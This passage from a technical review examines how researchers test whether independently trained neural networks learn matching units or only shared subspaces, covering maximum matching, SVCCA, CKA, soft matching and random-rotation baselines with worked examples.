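The clustering also uses predictions in only one direction. W predicts the second network from the first, and Wᵀ repeats the same weights. Two groups with the same span must each predict the other, so a full test would need a second map trained in the reverse direction. Li and colleagues mention in a footnote that B could include such a map.

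### Clustering by correlation

Their other method, spectral clustering, uses correlations and needs no trained map, so it could cover all five convolutional layers. Each unit of either network is a node in a graph, and an edge connects two units if their correlation exceeds a threshold (0.2 in a conv2 example). Unlike B, the graph also includes correlations between units of the same network.

The method gives each unit a position such that strongly connected units lie close together. If c_jk is the strength of the edge between units j and k, it looks for lists of numbers f, with one number per unit, that make

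½ Σ c_jk (f_j − f_k)²

as small as possible without simply giving every unit the same number. The solutions are eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the positions into a chosen number of clusters. Li and colleagues started with 40 clusters for conv1 and 100 for each of the other layers, then split the largest ones further.

The displayed conv1 clusters group edge detectors of the same orientation and patches of similar color. In conv2, one cluster combines four units from the first network (89, 90, 134 and 226) with three from the second (2, 39 and 83), all responding to green objects. Another has three units from each network that respond to red and magenta objects. These clusters fit the earlier suggestion that two networks may devote different numbers of units to similar content.

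For the deeper layers, the clustering adds evidence that correlated groups of units can extend across networks even where single matches are weak, but it also found many groups confined to one network. The final counts were 130 clusters in conv3, 155 in conv4 and 131 in conv5. Li and colleagues plotted the average correlation between the two networks within each cluster, but omitted clusters after the hundredth as part of a tail of zeros, which they attribute to clusters with units from only one network. That implies at least 30 single-network clusters in conv3, 55 in conv4 and 31 in conv5. K-means produces clusters from any data, so a useful baseline would be the number of mixed clusters that appear after randomly rotating one network's axes, but they do not report one.

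### Correlated groups need not have equal spans

Suppose each of the seven green-object units is the sum of a "greenness" signal common to all seven and a remainder of its own. The two parts are independent and have equal variance. Every pair of units then has a correlation of 0.5, well above the threshold, so the seven would form a tight cluster. Yet the best weighted sum of the four units in the first network explains only 40% of the variance of each unit in the second, and the three in the second explain only 37.5% of each unit in the first. Even an unlimited number of such units would explain only 50%, because greenness is the only direction the two groups share.

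A group of four units and a group of three can't have the same span unless one of the four is redundant, even if very similar images excite both groups. Four units span four dimensions unless one of them is a weighted sum of the others, and three units span at most three.

Correlation can also miss groups that span the same subspace. A unit spread evenly over more than 25 uncorrelated units has a correlation below 0.2 with each of them, so the graph would not connect it to any of them. The graph also has no edges for negative correlations, although a unit and its exact negative span the same line.

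The evidence for common subspaces with different bases is therefore strongest in conv1, where small groups of units predict much of the other network's activity. Even there, the unpenalized map left about a third of the variance unexplained and improved on single partners by at most 22 percentage points. Some units in every layer have near-perfect counterparts, so the claim that the basis vectors differ can hold only for the remaining units. Li and colleagues don't report whether the units with poor single partners are the ones that the sparse map predicts well. Elsewhere in the paper, they write more cautiously that the map between networks "can be possibly decoupled into transforms between small subspaces".

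Wang and colleagues called the 2015 study's methods for finding groups "somewhat heuristic" and replaced them with a direct test of how far each unit lies from the span of a group in the other network. John Hopcroft was a coauthor of both studies.

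## Testing whether whole layers span the same space

In 2015, Li and colleagues clustered units from two networks that respond to similar things, but they never checked whether each network's units in a cluster span the same space. Wang and colleagues turned this into a precise test with one adjustable number, the allowed error, and wrote an algorithm that finds all the units that pass.

### Matches between groups of units

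Take a group of units X from one network and a group Y from the same layer of another. Let z_x be the activation vector of unit x and |z_x| its length. The groups form an ε-approximate match if

dist(z_x, span of Y) ≤ ε|z_x| for every x in X, and

dist(z_y, span of X) ≤ ε|z_y| for every y in Y

Here dist is the distance from a vector to the closest weighted sum of the other group's vectors. If ε is 0, the two groups have exactly the same span. Each group has to predict the other, whereas the 2015 sparse mapping layer predicted in only one direction.

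Combining any two matches gives another match. Adding units to a group never shrinks its span, so every unit that passed before still passes. The union of all matches is therefore also a match, which Wang and colleagues call the maximum match. They score the similarity of two layers by the share of all units across both networks that belong to the maximum match.

The maximum match measures how much two layers have in common, but not whether they share it unit by unit or only in large groups. To distinguish these cases, Wang and colleagues define a simple match as one that is not a union of smaller matches. Their decomposition theorem states that every match is a union of simple matches. A match that isn't simple splits into smaller matches, which split again unless they are simple, and the splitting must end because the groups are finite. If two networks had the same units, their simple matches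 would contain one unit from each. If they shared small subspaces but used different axes, the simple matches would contain a few units from each. Large simple matches would mean that the networks share only the space that many units span together.

Simple matches can overlap, so they don't divide the units into separate groups. Let x₁ and y₁ both be (1, 0), and let x₂ be (0, 1) and y₂ be (1, 1). For small ε, x₁ and y₁ form a simple match. All four units together also form one, because x₂ and y₂ do not match without the other two.

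### The pruning algorithm on eight units

The algorithm finds the maximum match by starting with every unit in both layers and removing those that fail. The made-up example here compares two layers of four units each on five inputs, with ε set to 0.5.

| Network A | Network B |
|---|---|
| x₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | y₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| x₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | y₂ = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) |
| x₃ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | y₃ = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) |
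| x₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | y₄ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |

The first pass checks A's units against the span of B. The algorithm keeps x₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/2 and x₂ = (y₁ − y₂)/2 because both lie in that span. The closest vector to x₃ in the span is y₃/2, which leaves a remainder of length 0.71. This is above 0.5, so the algorithm removes x₃, and it removes x₄ for the same reason.

The second pass checks B's units against the remaining units of A, x₁ and x₂. It keeps y₁ and y₂ because y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. It removes y₃, which equals x₃ + x₄, because x₃ and x₄ are already gone. It also removes y₄, which nothing in A resembled even before the first pass. A third pass removes nothing, so the algorithm stops with x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂, for a similarity of 4/8 = 0.5. These four units form a simple match, because any smaller selection leaves some unit with a remainder of at least 0.71.

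The algorithm never discards a unit of the maximum match, because the remaining groups always contain that match and any unit that fails the test against them would also fail against the match alone. To find a simple match containing a given unit, Wang and colleagues start from the maximum match, try deleting each unit in turn, prune again, and keep the smaller result if it still contains the given unit.

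The score is limited because two layers can share much of their space and still have a small maximum match, or none at all. Here, all of A together predicts y₃ perfectly, and the spans of the two full layers share three of their four dimensions. But the maximum match contains only half of the units, because no units of A lie within the third shared dimension.

### Results on VGGs and ResNets

Wang and colleagues tested several VGGs and ResNets on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and a 16-layer VGG on ImageNet. For each experiment, they trained five networks from different seeds and averaged the similarity over all pairs. Similarity varied little from pair to pair. The accuracies they list for CIFAR-10 networks range from 91.1% to 95.3%.

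In most convolutional layers the maximum match was very small, and in deep networks it was almost empty. Layers near the input matched better, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the shared input and the small number of weights in an early filter. A 3×3 filter on a color image has only 27 weights, so before the ReLU, the 64 units of a VGG's first layer span at most 27 dimensions plus a constant, and the spans of two networks are almost certain to overlap. Layers near the output also matched well in some networks, probably because both networks have to give nearly the same answers. Consistent with this, the less accurate ImageNet networks did not match better near the output.

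Small simple matches were rare even at the two ends of the network, where the maximum match was large. Wang and colleagues found a few in fully connected layers and displayed the images that most activate those matches' units. But they concluded overall that almost no single unit or small set of units learns a similar representation in both networks.

Even two untrained networks matched to some extent. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because both networks' starting weights come from the same distribution. A moderate score is therefore not by itself evidence that training led two networks to the same solution.

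### What the threshold demands

These results look much bleaker than those of 2015, when five out of six units in the first layer had a recognizable partner. Much of the difference comes from the threshold. If the remainder has length ε|z_x|, then its squared length, or energy, is ε² of the unit's own. At ε = 0.5, the other group must reproduce at least 75% of the unit's energy. A single partner can do that only if the cosine of the angle between the two activation vectors is at least

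√(1 − ε²) = √0.75 ≈ 0.87

The 2015 threshold was a correlation of only 0.5, and even the average best partner in conv1, at 0.70, would fall short of 0.87.

However, cosines are not quite comparable to correlations, which subtract each unit's mean first. Wang and colleagues did not subtract it. ReLU outputs are never negative, so even unrelated units have a positive cosine. If two independent units each have a mean equal to their standard deviation, their correlation is 0 but their cosine is 0.5. Such a unit could also pass at ε = 0.5 with half of its variance unexplained, as long as the other group reproduced its mean. A cosine of 0.87 is therefore easier to reach than a correlation of 0.87, which makes it harder to attribute the nearly empty matches to a strict threshold.

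Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks learn different representations or whether subspace matching is a poor way to compare them. Their test weights every unit equally and requires each one to pass on its own. Other researchers asked instead whether two layers agree along the directions in which their activations vary most.

### SVCCA

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compares layers in two steps. The first keeps the highest-variance directions in each layer, enough to account for 99% of that layer's variance. The second, canonical correlation analysis, finds the weighted sum of one layer's kept directions and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The SVCCA score is the average of these correlations.

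In a toy experiment, Raghu and colleagues trained two networks to compute four simple functions of a single number. The most active units of the two networks looked quite different, but the top SVCCA directions were almost identical apart from their sign. They then compared two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Restricting a layer of 512 units to its top 25 SVCCA directions barely reduced the network's accuracy, so the directions the two networks shared carried most of what the later layers needed. Keeping only the 100 units most closely tied to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping the directions themselves. They inferred that each direction was spread over five or more units on average.

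Their results for whole layers were less favorable. Between networks trained from two different seeds, the first and last layers were similar but the middle layers differed, in line with the 2015 study. SVCCA's first step keeps only the strongest directions in each layer, but the method then gives the weakest of these the same weight as the strongest. If the networks disagree on many of the weak directions, this can pull down the average similarity.

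SVCCA ignores which axes a layer uses. If someone rotated all the units in one network's layer, the layer would keep the same high-variance subspace, and the second step would find the same best pairs using different weights, so the score would not change. Raghu and colleagues present this as an advantage for studying distributed codes. But it also means that two layers can get a perfect score whether their units are identical or one layer's units are a random rotation of the other's.

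### Linear CKA

The measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), starts from pairs of images instead of units. For each network, it takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of images, which gives a table of how similar the network makes them. The score is the cosine between the two networks' tables, treated as long lists of numbers. If X and Y hold the activations, with one row per image, one column per unit and every column's mean subtracted, then

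CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A rotation leaves every dot product unchanged, so it cannot affect the score. The earlier two-unit networks, in which no unit had an exact counterpart, have a CKA of exactly 1.

CKA can also be written in terms of each layer's principal directions, the uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. For every pair of principal directions, one from each layer, it multiplies the squared cosine between them by both of their variances, then adds up the results. A shared direction with ten times the variance in both networks therefore counts a hundred times as much.

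Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten networks that differed only in their random seed. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was in the same position. On a ten-layer convolutional network, linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the two versions of SVCCA 9.9% and 15.1%. On Transformers trained to translate, however, SVCCA succeeded 76% to 91% of the time, depending on where in each block they read the activations. A measure passes this test by ranking the right layer first, so the results are little guide to how much of that layer the two networks share.

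The networks shared far fewer high-variance directions than there were units in the layer. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 units, they shared about ten, the same as the number of CIFAR-10 categories.

### The shared response model

Neuroscientists use the shared response model to align brain recordings from different people. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, applied it to networks. It represents the activations X_i of every network i as a rotated version of one common set of responses S, by minimizing

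Σ ‖X_i − W_i S‖²

where the columns of each W_i have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Lu and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks and ten ResNet-18s on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. In the last hidden layer of the small networks, the common responses explained 91% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100. They explained less in earlier layers and in the ResNets. Lu and colleagues suggest that early layers and larger networks have more freedom to settle on different representations.

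By design, this model does not depend on a network's axes, since W_i absorbs any rotation of network i. Lu and colleagues prove that two layers fit the model perfectly if and only if their tables of similarities between images, which CKA also compares, are identical. In a simulation, they multiplied one network's activations by ten random rotations or permutations, and the model aligned the copies. Reordering units counts as a rotation in this model, so a good fit does not show whether two real networks differ by a reordering or by some other rotation.

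### Why the scores disagree

The same pair of layers can score zero on one of these methods and nearly one on another. Suppose each layer has 64 units, and its activations have a mean of zero and vary along 64 uncorrelated directions. Ten directions have a variance of 10 and are the same in both networks. The other 54 have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to anything in the other network. Every unit mixes all 64 directions with weights of equal size.

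| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Maximum match at ε = 0.5 | 0 |
| SVCCA | 0.16 |
| Share of variance that linear regression explains | 0.65 |
| Linear CKA | 0.95 |

The ten shared directions carry 100 of the 154 units of variance, so the regression score is 0.65. Because every unit mixes the directions in the same way, each one has 35% of its energy outside the other network's span. This exceeds the 25% limit, so pruning removes all 128 units. SVCCA averages ten correlations of 1 with more than fifty of 0. CKA weights each shared direction by 10 × 10 and each private one by 1 × 1, which gives 1,000/1,054, or about 0.95.

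This example has the structure that Kornblith and colleagues found in their last hidden layer, with about ten strong shared directions among 64. Two layers can therefore have an almost empty maximum match and still share a subspace that holds most of the variance, and they can have a CKA near 1 without having the same span. All four scores would stay the same if the two networks mixed the same ten strong directions into their units in unrelated ways.

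### Linear maps, rotations and permutations side by side

A difference in axes can be detected only with a measure that depends on them. In their 2025 audit of convergent learning, Kapoor and colleagues fitted a linear map, a rotation and a permutation to the same pairs of layers. They scored each by the correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out images. They used the same ResNets and VGGs as in their one-to-one comparison, trained on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet.

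The linear and rotation scores fell with depth, as the one-to-one scores did. As in the comparison by Nelson and colleagues, linear maps scored only slightly higher than rotations, and permutations scored lowest. Kapoor and colleagues say the deeper layers' alignment stayed above 0.5, but this can be true only of the linear and rotation scores, since the permutation scores fell much lower.

| Network | CIFAR-100, lowest to highest layer score | ImageNet, lowest to highest layer score |
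|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.20 to 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 to 0.83 | 0.23 to 0.79 |
| VGG-16 | 0.28 to 0.77 | 0.29 to 0.75 |
| VGG-19 | 0.27 to 0.76 | 0.29 to 0.80 |

The gap between the permutation and rotation results measures how much of the networks' agreement lies in a shared space but not in matching individual neurons. A ResNet-50 trained without labels showed the same ordering and the same decline with depth.

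This decline with depth is the opposite of what Lu and colleagues saw in their small networks, where the last hidden layer aligned best. Those networks had only three hidden layers, and the last fed directly into the classification, which may have left it little freedom to vary.

How well two layers align also depends on the images. Kapoor and colleagues repeated the rotation test on 17 altered sets of photographs, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy versions. The early layers aligned about as well as before, but the deeper layers aligned less well, especially on the sets that the networks classified poorly.

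They also followed the rotation score during training. Most of the alignment appeared within the first epoch, a single pass through the training data, well before accuracy peaked. The earliest convolutional layers aligned well even before training, which sometimes lowered their scores a little. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the images and the architecture drive convergence more than the final solution to the task does. The evidence for this is weaker than it may sound, because one epoch of ImageNet includes about 1.3 million labeled photographs, enough to learn a good deal about the task. They acknowledge that they did not determine when in the epoch the rise occurred and that their measures might miss later changes. The rotation score also can't show when the axes settle. Lu and colleagues, using a different measure, saw alignment increase over the course of training.

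In vision transformers, alignment again fell with depth and rotations again did nearly as well as linear maps, but there was no sign of common axes. Randomly rotating one network's activations left the permutation score about the same, whereas in the convolutional networks it usually lowered the score. Kapoor and colleagues analyzed only the vector for the classification token, an extra input that collects information from the whole image. If they read it from the residual stream, as seems likely, the absence of common axes is unsurprising, because no activation function acts on that stream unit by unit.

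In the language model Pythia-160M, the three maps ranked in the same order, but alignment stayed high at all depths. Alignment peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text and then leveled off or declined slightly, although the model's predictions kept improving up to 300 billion tokens.

### Before and after the nonlinearity

The result also depends on where in a layer the researcher records the activations. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, recorded each unit before and after the activation function. Their networks were versions of AlexNet that learned from images without category labels. They replaced the ReLU with the softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth curve of similar shape, and then added random noise to imitate the variability of real neurons. The seeds set both the starting weights and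 the order of the training data.

For each pair of networks, Thobani and colleagues used linear regression with a penalty on large weights to predict one network's responses from the other's, fitting it on 8,000 images and testing it on 2,000 others. Predictions were good at every layer before the activation function, but only moderately good after it, especially in the middle layers. Agreement returned before the next layer's activation function and fell again after it, a pattern they call "zippering".

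The same pattern appears in the earlier pair of small networks with four ReLUs each, one using x₁ and x₂ and the other using the rotated values y₁ and y₂. Before the ReLUs, each network's values are an exact linear function of the other's. After the ReLUs, if x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero, the best linear prediction from the other network's units explains only about 85% of each unit's variance. The next layer's output doesn't depend on the directions in which the two networks differ, so the agreement is complete again there.

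Yamins and Nayebi, who offer a theorem to explain the pattern, describe the recovery in real networks similarly. A linear step that kept every direction at full strength could not make two different spans match, so the next layer's weights must shrink the directions found in only one seed.

Thobani and colleagues also tested whether the drop after the activation function meant that the networks' outputs were no longer closely related. To predict one network's outputs from the other's, they inverted the softplus, applied a fitted linear map, and applied the softplus again. This worked much better than a plain linear map. A seven-layer network trained on a million examples to make the same predictions did not do substantially better than this method. Most of the predictable relationship between the networks is therefore linear before the activation function, which then makes it harder for a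 linear map to capture.

If the two networks had the same units in a different order, applying the same function to every unit would keep matching units matched. The drop is therefore evidence that the axes differ at least in part. Soft matching, which extends one-to-one matching to layers of different sizes, also predicted the outputs worse than any other method tested.

The size of the effect in standard ReLU networks remains uncertain, since the noise and the softplus may both influence it. But the effect could still help explain the nearly empty matches that Wang and colleagues found, because they recorded units after the ReLU, where Thobani and colleagues would expect the least linear agreement. The values before the ReLU cannot be recovered from those recordings, since a ReLU maps every negative value to zero, but repeating the matching test on values recorded before the ReLU would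 avoid the problem.

Thobani and colleagues suspect that an unrestricted linear map is still looser than necessary. They propose confining it to particular subspaces, so that a unit could mix only with certain others before the activation function. They have not yet estimated these subspaces, which are close to the small shared subspaces that Li and colleagues had in mind in 2015.

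## Comparing a network's own axes with randomly rotated ones

Permutations fit independently trained networks less well than rotations do, but a permutation score is hard to interpret on its own. If the units of two layers match with an average correlation of 0.35, we need to know what score the same search would give for layers that share a space but have unrelated axes. Khosla and Williams proposed testing this by randomly rotating one network's activations, matching the units again, and checking whether the score falls.

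The convergent basis hypothesis predicts that randomly rotating one network's axes will lower their match score with the other network's axes, because the rotation turns them away from their counterparts. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, the score should stay the same, because the two networks' axes were already randomly oriented relative to each other. The test needs a score that depends on the axes, which rules out CKA and SVCCA.

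### Turning the axes gradually

Khosla and Williams draw a rotation Q at random, with every rotation equally likely (they leave out reflections here). In a space with many dimensions, a rotation consists of ordinary turns in separate planes, each with its own angle. The fractional rotation

Q^α = exp(α log Q)

turns each plane by α times its full angle. At α = 0 the network keeps its native basis, and at α = 1 its axes are completely random. If X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one column per unit, the test tracks the similarity between XQ^α and Y as α rises.

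Suppose each network has a layer of 256 uncorrelated units with equal variance. The angles of a large random rotation spread almost evenly from −180° to 180°, so the correlation between a rotated axis and the original axis is about sin(πα)/(πα). The two hypotheses then predict these average correlations between matched units:

| α | Same units in a different order | Same span, unrelated axes |
|---|---|---|
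| 0 | 1.00 | about 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | about 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | about 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | about 0.2 |
| 1 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 |

A rotation can also raise the score. In the earlier pair of networks with two units each, the best one-to-one match between the networks' own axes averages 0.71. Rotating the first network's axes by 45° in the right direction gives (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which are the second network's units, so the score rises to 1. With hundreds of units, a random rotation has almost no chance of producing such an alignment.

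### Soft matching for layers of different widths

One-to-one matching requires two layers of the same size. To compare different architectures, Khosla and Williams generalized it with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest total cost. Each unit of X sends out 1/N_x of the goods and each unit of Y receives 1/N_y, where N_x and N_y are the numbers of units. Moving goods between two units costs less when their tuning curves (their responses across a set of inputs) are more similar.

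If x_i and y_j are the activation vectors, shifted to a mean of zero and scaled to length 1, then x_i · y_j is their correlation. The soft matching score is

s(X, Y) = max over P of Σ P_ij (x_i · y_j)

Here P_ij is the weight that the plan P gives to matching unit i of X with unit j of Y. No weight can be negative, every row of P must add up to 1/N_x, and every column must add up to 1/N_y. For layers of equal size, the best plan pairs the units one to one, and the score is the average correlation across the pairs.

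Semi-matching also works for layers of different sizes, since it matches each unit to its best partner. Khosla and Williams use three small networks to show why it can mislead. X and Y have three units each, and no unit of X resembles any unit of Y. Z has six units, three that match those in X and three that match those in Y. Semi-matching gives a perfect 1 from X to Z and from Y to Z, although X and Y have a similarity of 0. A wide network can therefore look similar to very different networks. The result also depends on the direction, since semi-matching from Z to X gives only 0.5.

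Soft matching gives 0.5 in both directions. Each unit of X has a mass of 1/3 to move, but its counterpart in Z can receive only 1/6. The remaining 1/6 has to go to a unit with a similarity of 0, so the score is 3 × 1/6 × 1 = 0.5.

This correction makes scores for layers of different widths hard to compare with scores for layers of equal width. If one layer has k times as many units as the other, and the wider layer's units are uncorrelated, the soft matching score cannot exceed 1/√k. For example, the last convolutional layer has 64 channels in a standard ResNet20 and 512 in a standard VGG16, which would limit the score to 0.35. How much the score changes under rotation is therefore easier to interpret than the score.

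"Soft matching" also refers to more than one score. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) finds the same plan P, but uses it to mix the source units and then correlates each mixture with its target. If all six units of Z are uncorrelated, predicting X from Z gives a score of about 0.71 instead of 0.5, because each mixture contains equal parts of one correct unit and one unrelated unit.

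### The chance level

Suppose two layers each have n uncorrelated units with equal variance and exactly the same span. If one layer's axes are random relative to the other's, the correlations between one of its units and the n units of the other layer are the coordinates of a random vector of length 1. Their squares add up to 1, so a typical correlation is about 1/√n. The coordinates approximately follow a bell curve, and the largest of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The best match is therefore roughly

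√(2 ln n / n)

For n = 256, the formula gives 0.21. It is exact only in the limit of very wide layers, and the true average here is closer to 0.18. One-to-one matching lowers the average slightly further because two units can't share a partner.

The formula gives a rough baseline for the 2015 networks of Li and colleagues.

| Layer (units) | Average correlation, one-to-one | Chance level for uncorrelated units |
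|---|---|---|
| conv1 (96) | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| conv2 (256) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| conv3 (384) | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| conv4 (384) | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| conv5 (256) | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Every layer is well above this baseline, but the worst-matched units in conv1, with best correlations of about 0.3, match no better than randomly oriented axes would.

Real units are correlated, however, which raises the chance level. When many units rise and fall together, the layer's activity varies mainly along fewer than n directions. Suppose 256 units vary along only 64 directions, all equally strong and the same in both networks. Two randomly oriented axes then have a typical correlation of 1/√64 instead of 1/√256. Each unit still has 256 candidates, so the chance level doubles to about 0.35. If the activity in conv4 varied along well under 100 equally strong directions, unrelated axes could produce its whole average of 0.34.

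The chance level can also be lower than the formula gives. If the networks share only part of their span, the chance level for a unit is multiplied by r, the correlation between that unit and its best linear prediction from the other network. Both effects differ from layer to layer, so no general formula can replace the measured baseline. Rotating the actual activations accounts for both because it preserves the span and the variances along its directions.

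### Seeds, architectures and datasets

Khosla and Williams first illustrated the effect of rotation on single units by randomly rotating the 64 first-layer filters (each 11 by 11 pixels in three colors) of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The original filters include many clear edge detectors, which almost entirely disappear after the rotation. Each rotated filter is a weighted sum of all 64 originals, which differ in orientation, color and scale. In the first layer, rotating the filters is equivalent to rotating the activations before the ReLU, so CKA and similar measures do not distinguish between the two sets. The demonstration shows that the native axes are special within this one network, but not that other networks share them.

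The main experiment compared pairs of networks at an early and a late convolutional layer. It paired ResNet20s trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, a ResNet20 with a VGG16, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100. In all three comparisons, the soft matching score was highest in the native basis and fell gradually as α increased. Khosla and Williams conclude that the networks converge on similar, "though obviously not identical", bases.

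ResNet20 and VGG16 differ in depth, width and wiring, so the axes they share can't come from one particular design. The result across datasets suggests that networks don't need the same category labels to develop related axes. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both consist of small color photographs, so the networks still learned from similar images.

Khosla and Williams plot the scores but don't state how far they fall. They describe the alignment as above chance. This fits the finding by Kapoor and colleagues that a random rotation usually lowered the permutation score in larger convolutional networks. Yamins and Nayebi cite both studies as consistent with their theory of why units should converge. Khosla is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.

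### Choosing partners on one set of inputs and scoring them on another

Soft matching chooses and scores partners on the same inputs, which inflates the score when there are few inputs. On 100 images, two unrelated units have a correlation of around 0.1, positive or negative, by chance, and the best of 256 candidates reaches about 0.3. On 10,000 images, the best candidate reaches only about 0.03. This inflation disappears as the number of images grows, but the chance level of a randomly rotated basis remains even with unlimited images.

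Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the rotation test to more kinds of networks and to brain recordings. The full study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. It introduced a matching score that removes the inflation by splitting the inputs. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, describe the calculation in two steps:

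1. On the training inputs, match each unit j of the target network Y to the unit m(j) of the source network X that has the largest correlation with it, ignoring the sign. Several target units may share a source unit.
2. On the test inputs, keep these partners and calculate the average correlation

s = (1/N_y) Σ σ_j · corr(x_m(j), y_j)

Here σ_j is +1 or −1, matching the sign of the correlation on the training inputs. A partner chosen only because of a chance correlation on the training inputs has an expected correlation of zero on the test inputs, so it adds nothing to the score on average.

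This is a form of semi-matching, and it still favors wide source networks. That bias matters less within a single rotation test, because X has the same number of units at every α.

Khosla and colleagues found consistent axes across artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives. According to de Varda and colleagues' summary of the full study, vision and audio networks were reliably better aligned in their native bases than after random rotations. Because the effect also appeared in audio networks, it is less likely to depend on something peculiar to photographs, such as the prominence of edges.

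### The gap to the best rotation

A fall in the score shows that the native basis is better than a random one, but not how close it is to the best possible basis. To estimate the best, de Varda and colleagues search for the rotation Q* that maximizes the matching score. They write Q* = exp(S), where S is a table of numbers in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Every such table gives a valid rotation, so an ordinary training algorithm can adjust the entries without further constraints. They start the search from the native basis and use a separate set of inputs to choose among the rotations it finds. They then compute the final score on test inputs not used in the search.

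The native score would equal the best score if the native axes had exact counterparts, and the random score if they were arbitrary. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes of convolutional networks and perceptual areas of the brain score much closer to the best rotation than those of language models, which still beat random axes by a small margin.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. Before any alignment, units with the same index had an average correlation of 0.005, as expected when the order of the units is arbitrary. Rotating one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible raised the average to 0.902. Either hypothesis could explain this increase, since reordering the units also counts as a rotation.

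The fits by Nelson and colleagues suggest that the gap can be large even in image networks. Allowing rotations instead of only permutations cut the average error by 46% for their pair of ResNet-18s, compared with 32% for the Pythia-160M pair. This seems to conflict with the ranking de Varda and colleagues give, but the two measures weight units differently. Nelson and colleagues measured distances between whole activation vectors, so high-variance units count more, whereas the matching score counts every target unit equally. The errors also have no random-rotation baseline. "Much closer" therefore describes the matching score and isn't evidence that image networks share nearly all their axes.

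### Sensory cortex

Khosla and colleagues also found consistent axes between individual brains, and between brain areas and artificial networks trained on the same sense. Khosla and Williams used brain scans of four people who each saw the same 1,000 photographs three times, and compared four image networks with three streams of the visual system. Linear prediction ranked the networks similarly for every stream. Soft matching, which depends on the axes, favored convolutional networks over transformers as models of the ventral stream, the one that supports object recognition, and all four networks matched that stream better than the other two. However, each unit in these scans is a voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons, so the preferences that agree are those of local populations and not necessarily of single cells. Shared preferences for faces, places or food might reflect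 how much these things matter to people. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks also develop units selective for such categories without any information about their biological importance, and proposes that particular axes improve performance when a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately.

### How a score can fall without matching units

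The soft matching score can fall after a random rotation even when units have no individual counterparts. Suppose the activity of every unit in two networks rises with how busy an image is, busyness accounts for a quarter of each unit's variance, and the rest of the unit's activity is unrelated to anything in the other network. Every unit of one network has a correlation of 0.25 with every unit of the other, so the soft matching score is 0.25 however the units are paired. After a random rotation of one network, activity along about half of its axes rises with busyness and activity along the other half falls. The positive and negative correlations nearly cancel, and the score drops to about 0.

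In this example, all the axes of both native bases lean toward the same signal, but no unit has a partner that resembles it more than any other unit does. Photographs make many ReLU units rise and fall together, so a shared signal could explain some of the drop that Khosla and Williams observed. Pairing the native units at random would show how much, because it would keep the shared signal but break up any true pairs.

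The held-out matching score does not have this problem. In the same example with 256 units per network, the native score is again 0.25. After the rotation, one of the new axes happens to depend heavily on busyness, and every target unit can be matched to it, which raises the score to about 0.43. A fall in the held-out score is therefore better evidence of convergence than a fall in the soft matching score, at least when a common signal like this is present.

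Even a genuine fall in the average correlation doesn't mean that most units have partners. Suppose two layers of 256 uncorrelated units have the same span, 26 of the units are exact copies, and the other 230 have unrelated axes. The copies have correlations of 1 and the rest have correlations of about 0.18, for an average of 0.27. A random rotation lowers this to 0.18. The test would support the convergent basis hypothesis even though 90% of the units have no partner. An average of 0.27 could equally come from a layer in which every unit has a slightly better partner than expected by chance and none has a close one.

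Even if the score falls after nearly every random rotation, that does not show how many units recur. The score averages over hundreds of units, so it varies little from one rotation to the next, and even a small difference from the native basis will appear almost every time. To count the recurring units, researchers need the correlation of each matched pair and the range of correlations that the same search finds after a rotation. In the 2015 networks, every layer that Li and colleagues displayed had a few pairs with near-perfect correlations, well above any plausible chance level, so at least some units there have individual counterparts.

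## Rotating, splicing and averaging networks

Match scores measure how similar two sets of activations are, but not whether the differences affect the layers that use those activations. To test this, researchers rotate a layer of a trained network, average the weights of two networks, or attach the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another, then measure how well the resulting network works.

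### Rotating a layer and retraining the layers above it

Brown and colleagues started with a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's values just before the ReLU, froze that layer, and retrained all the layers above it on the same images. They then repeated these steps with the second layer and continued up the network.

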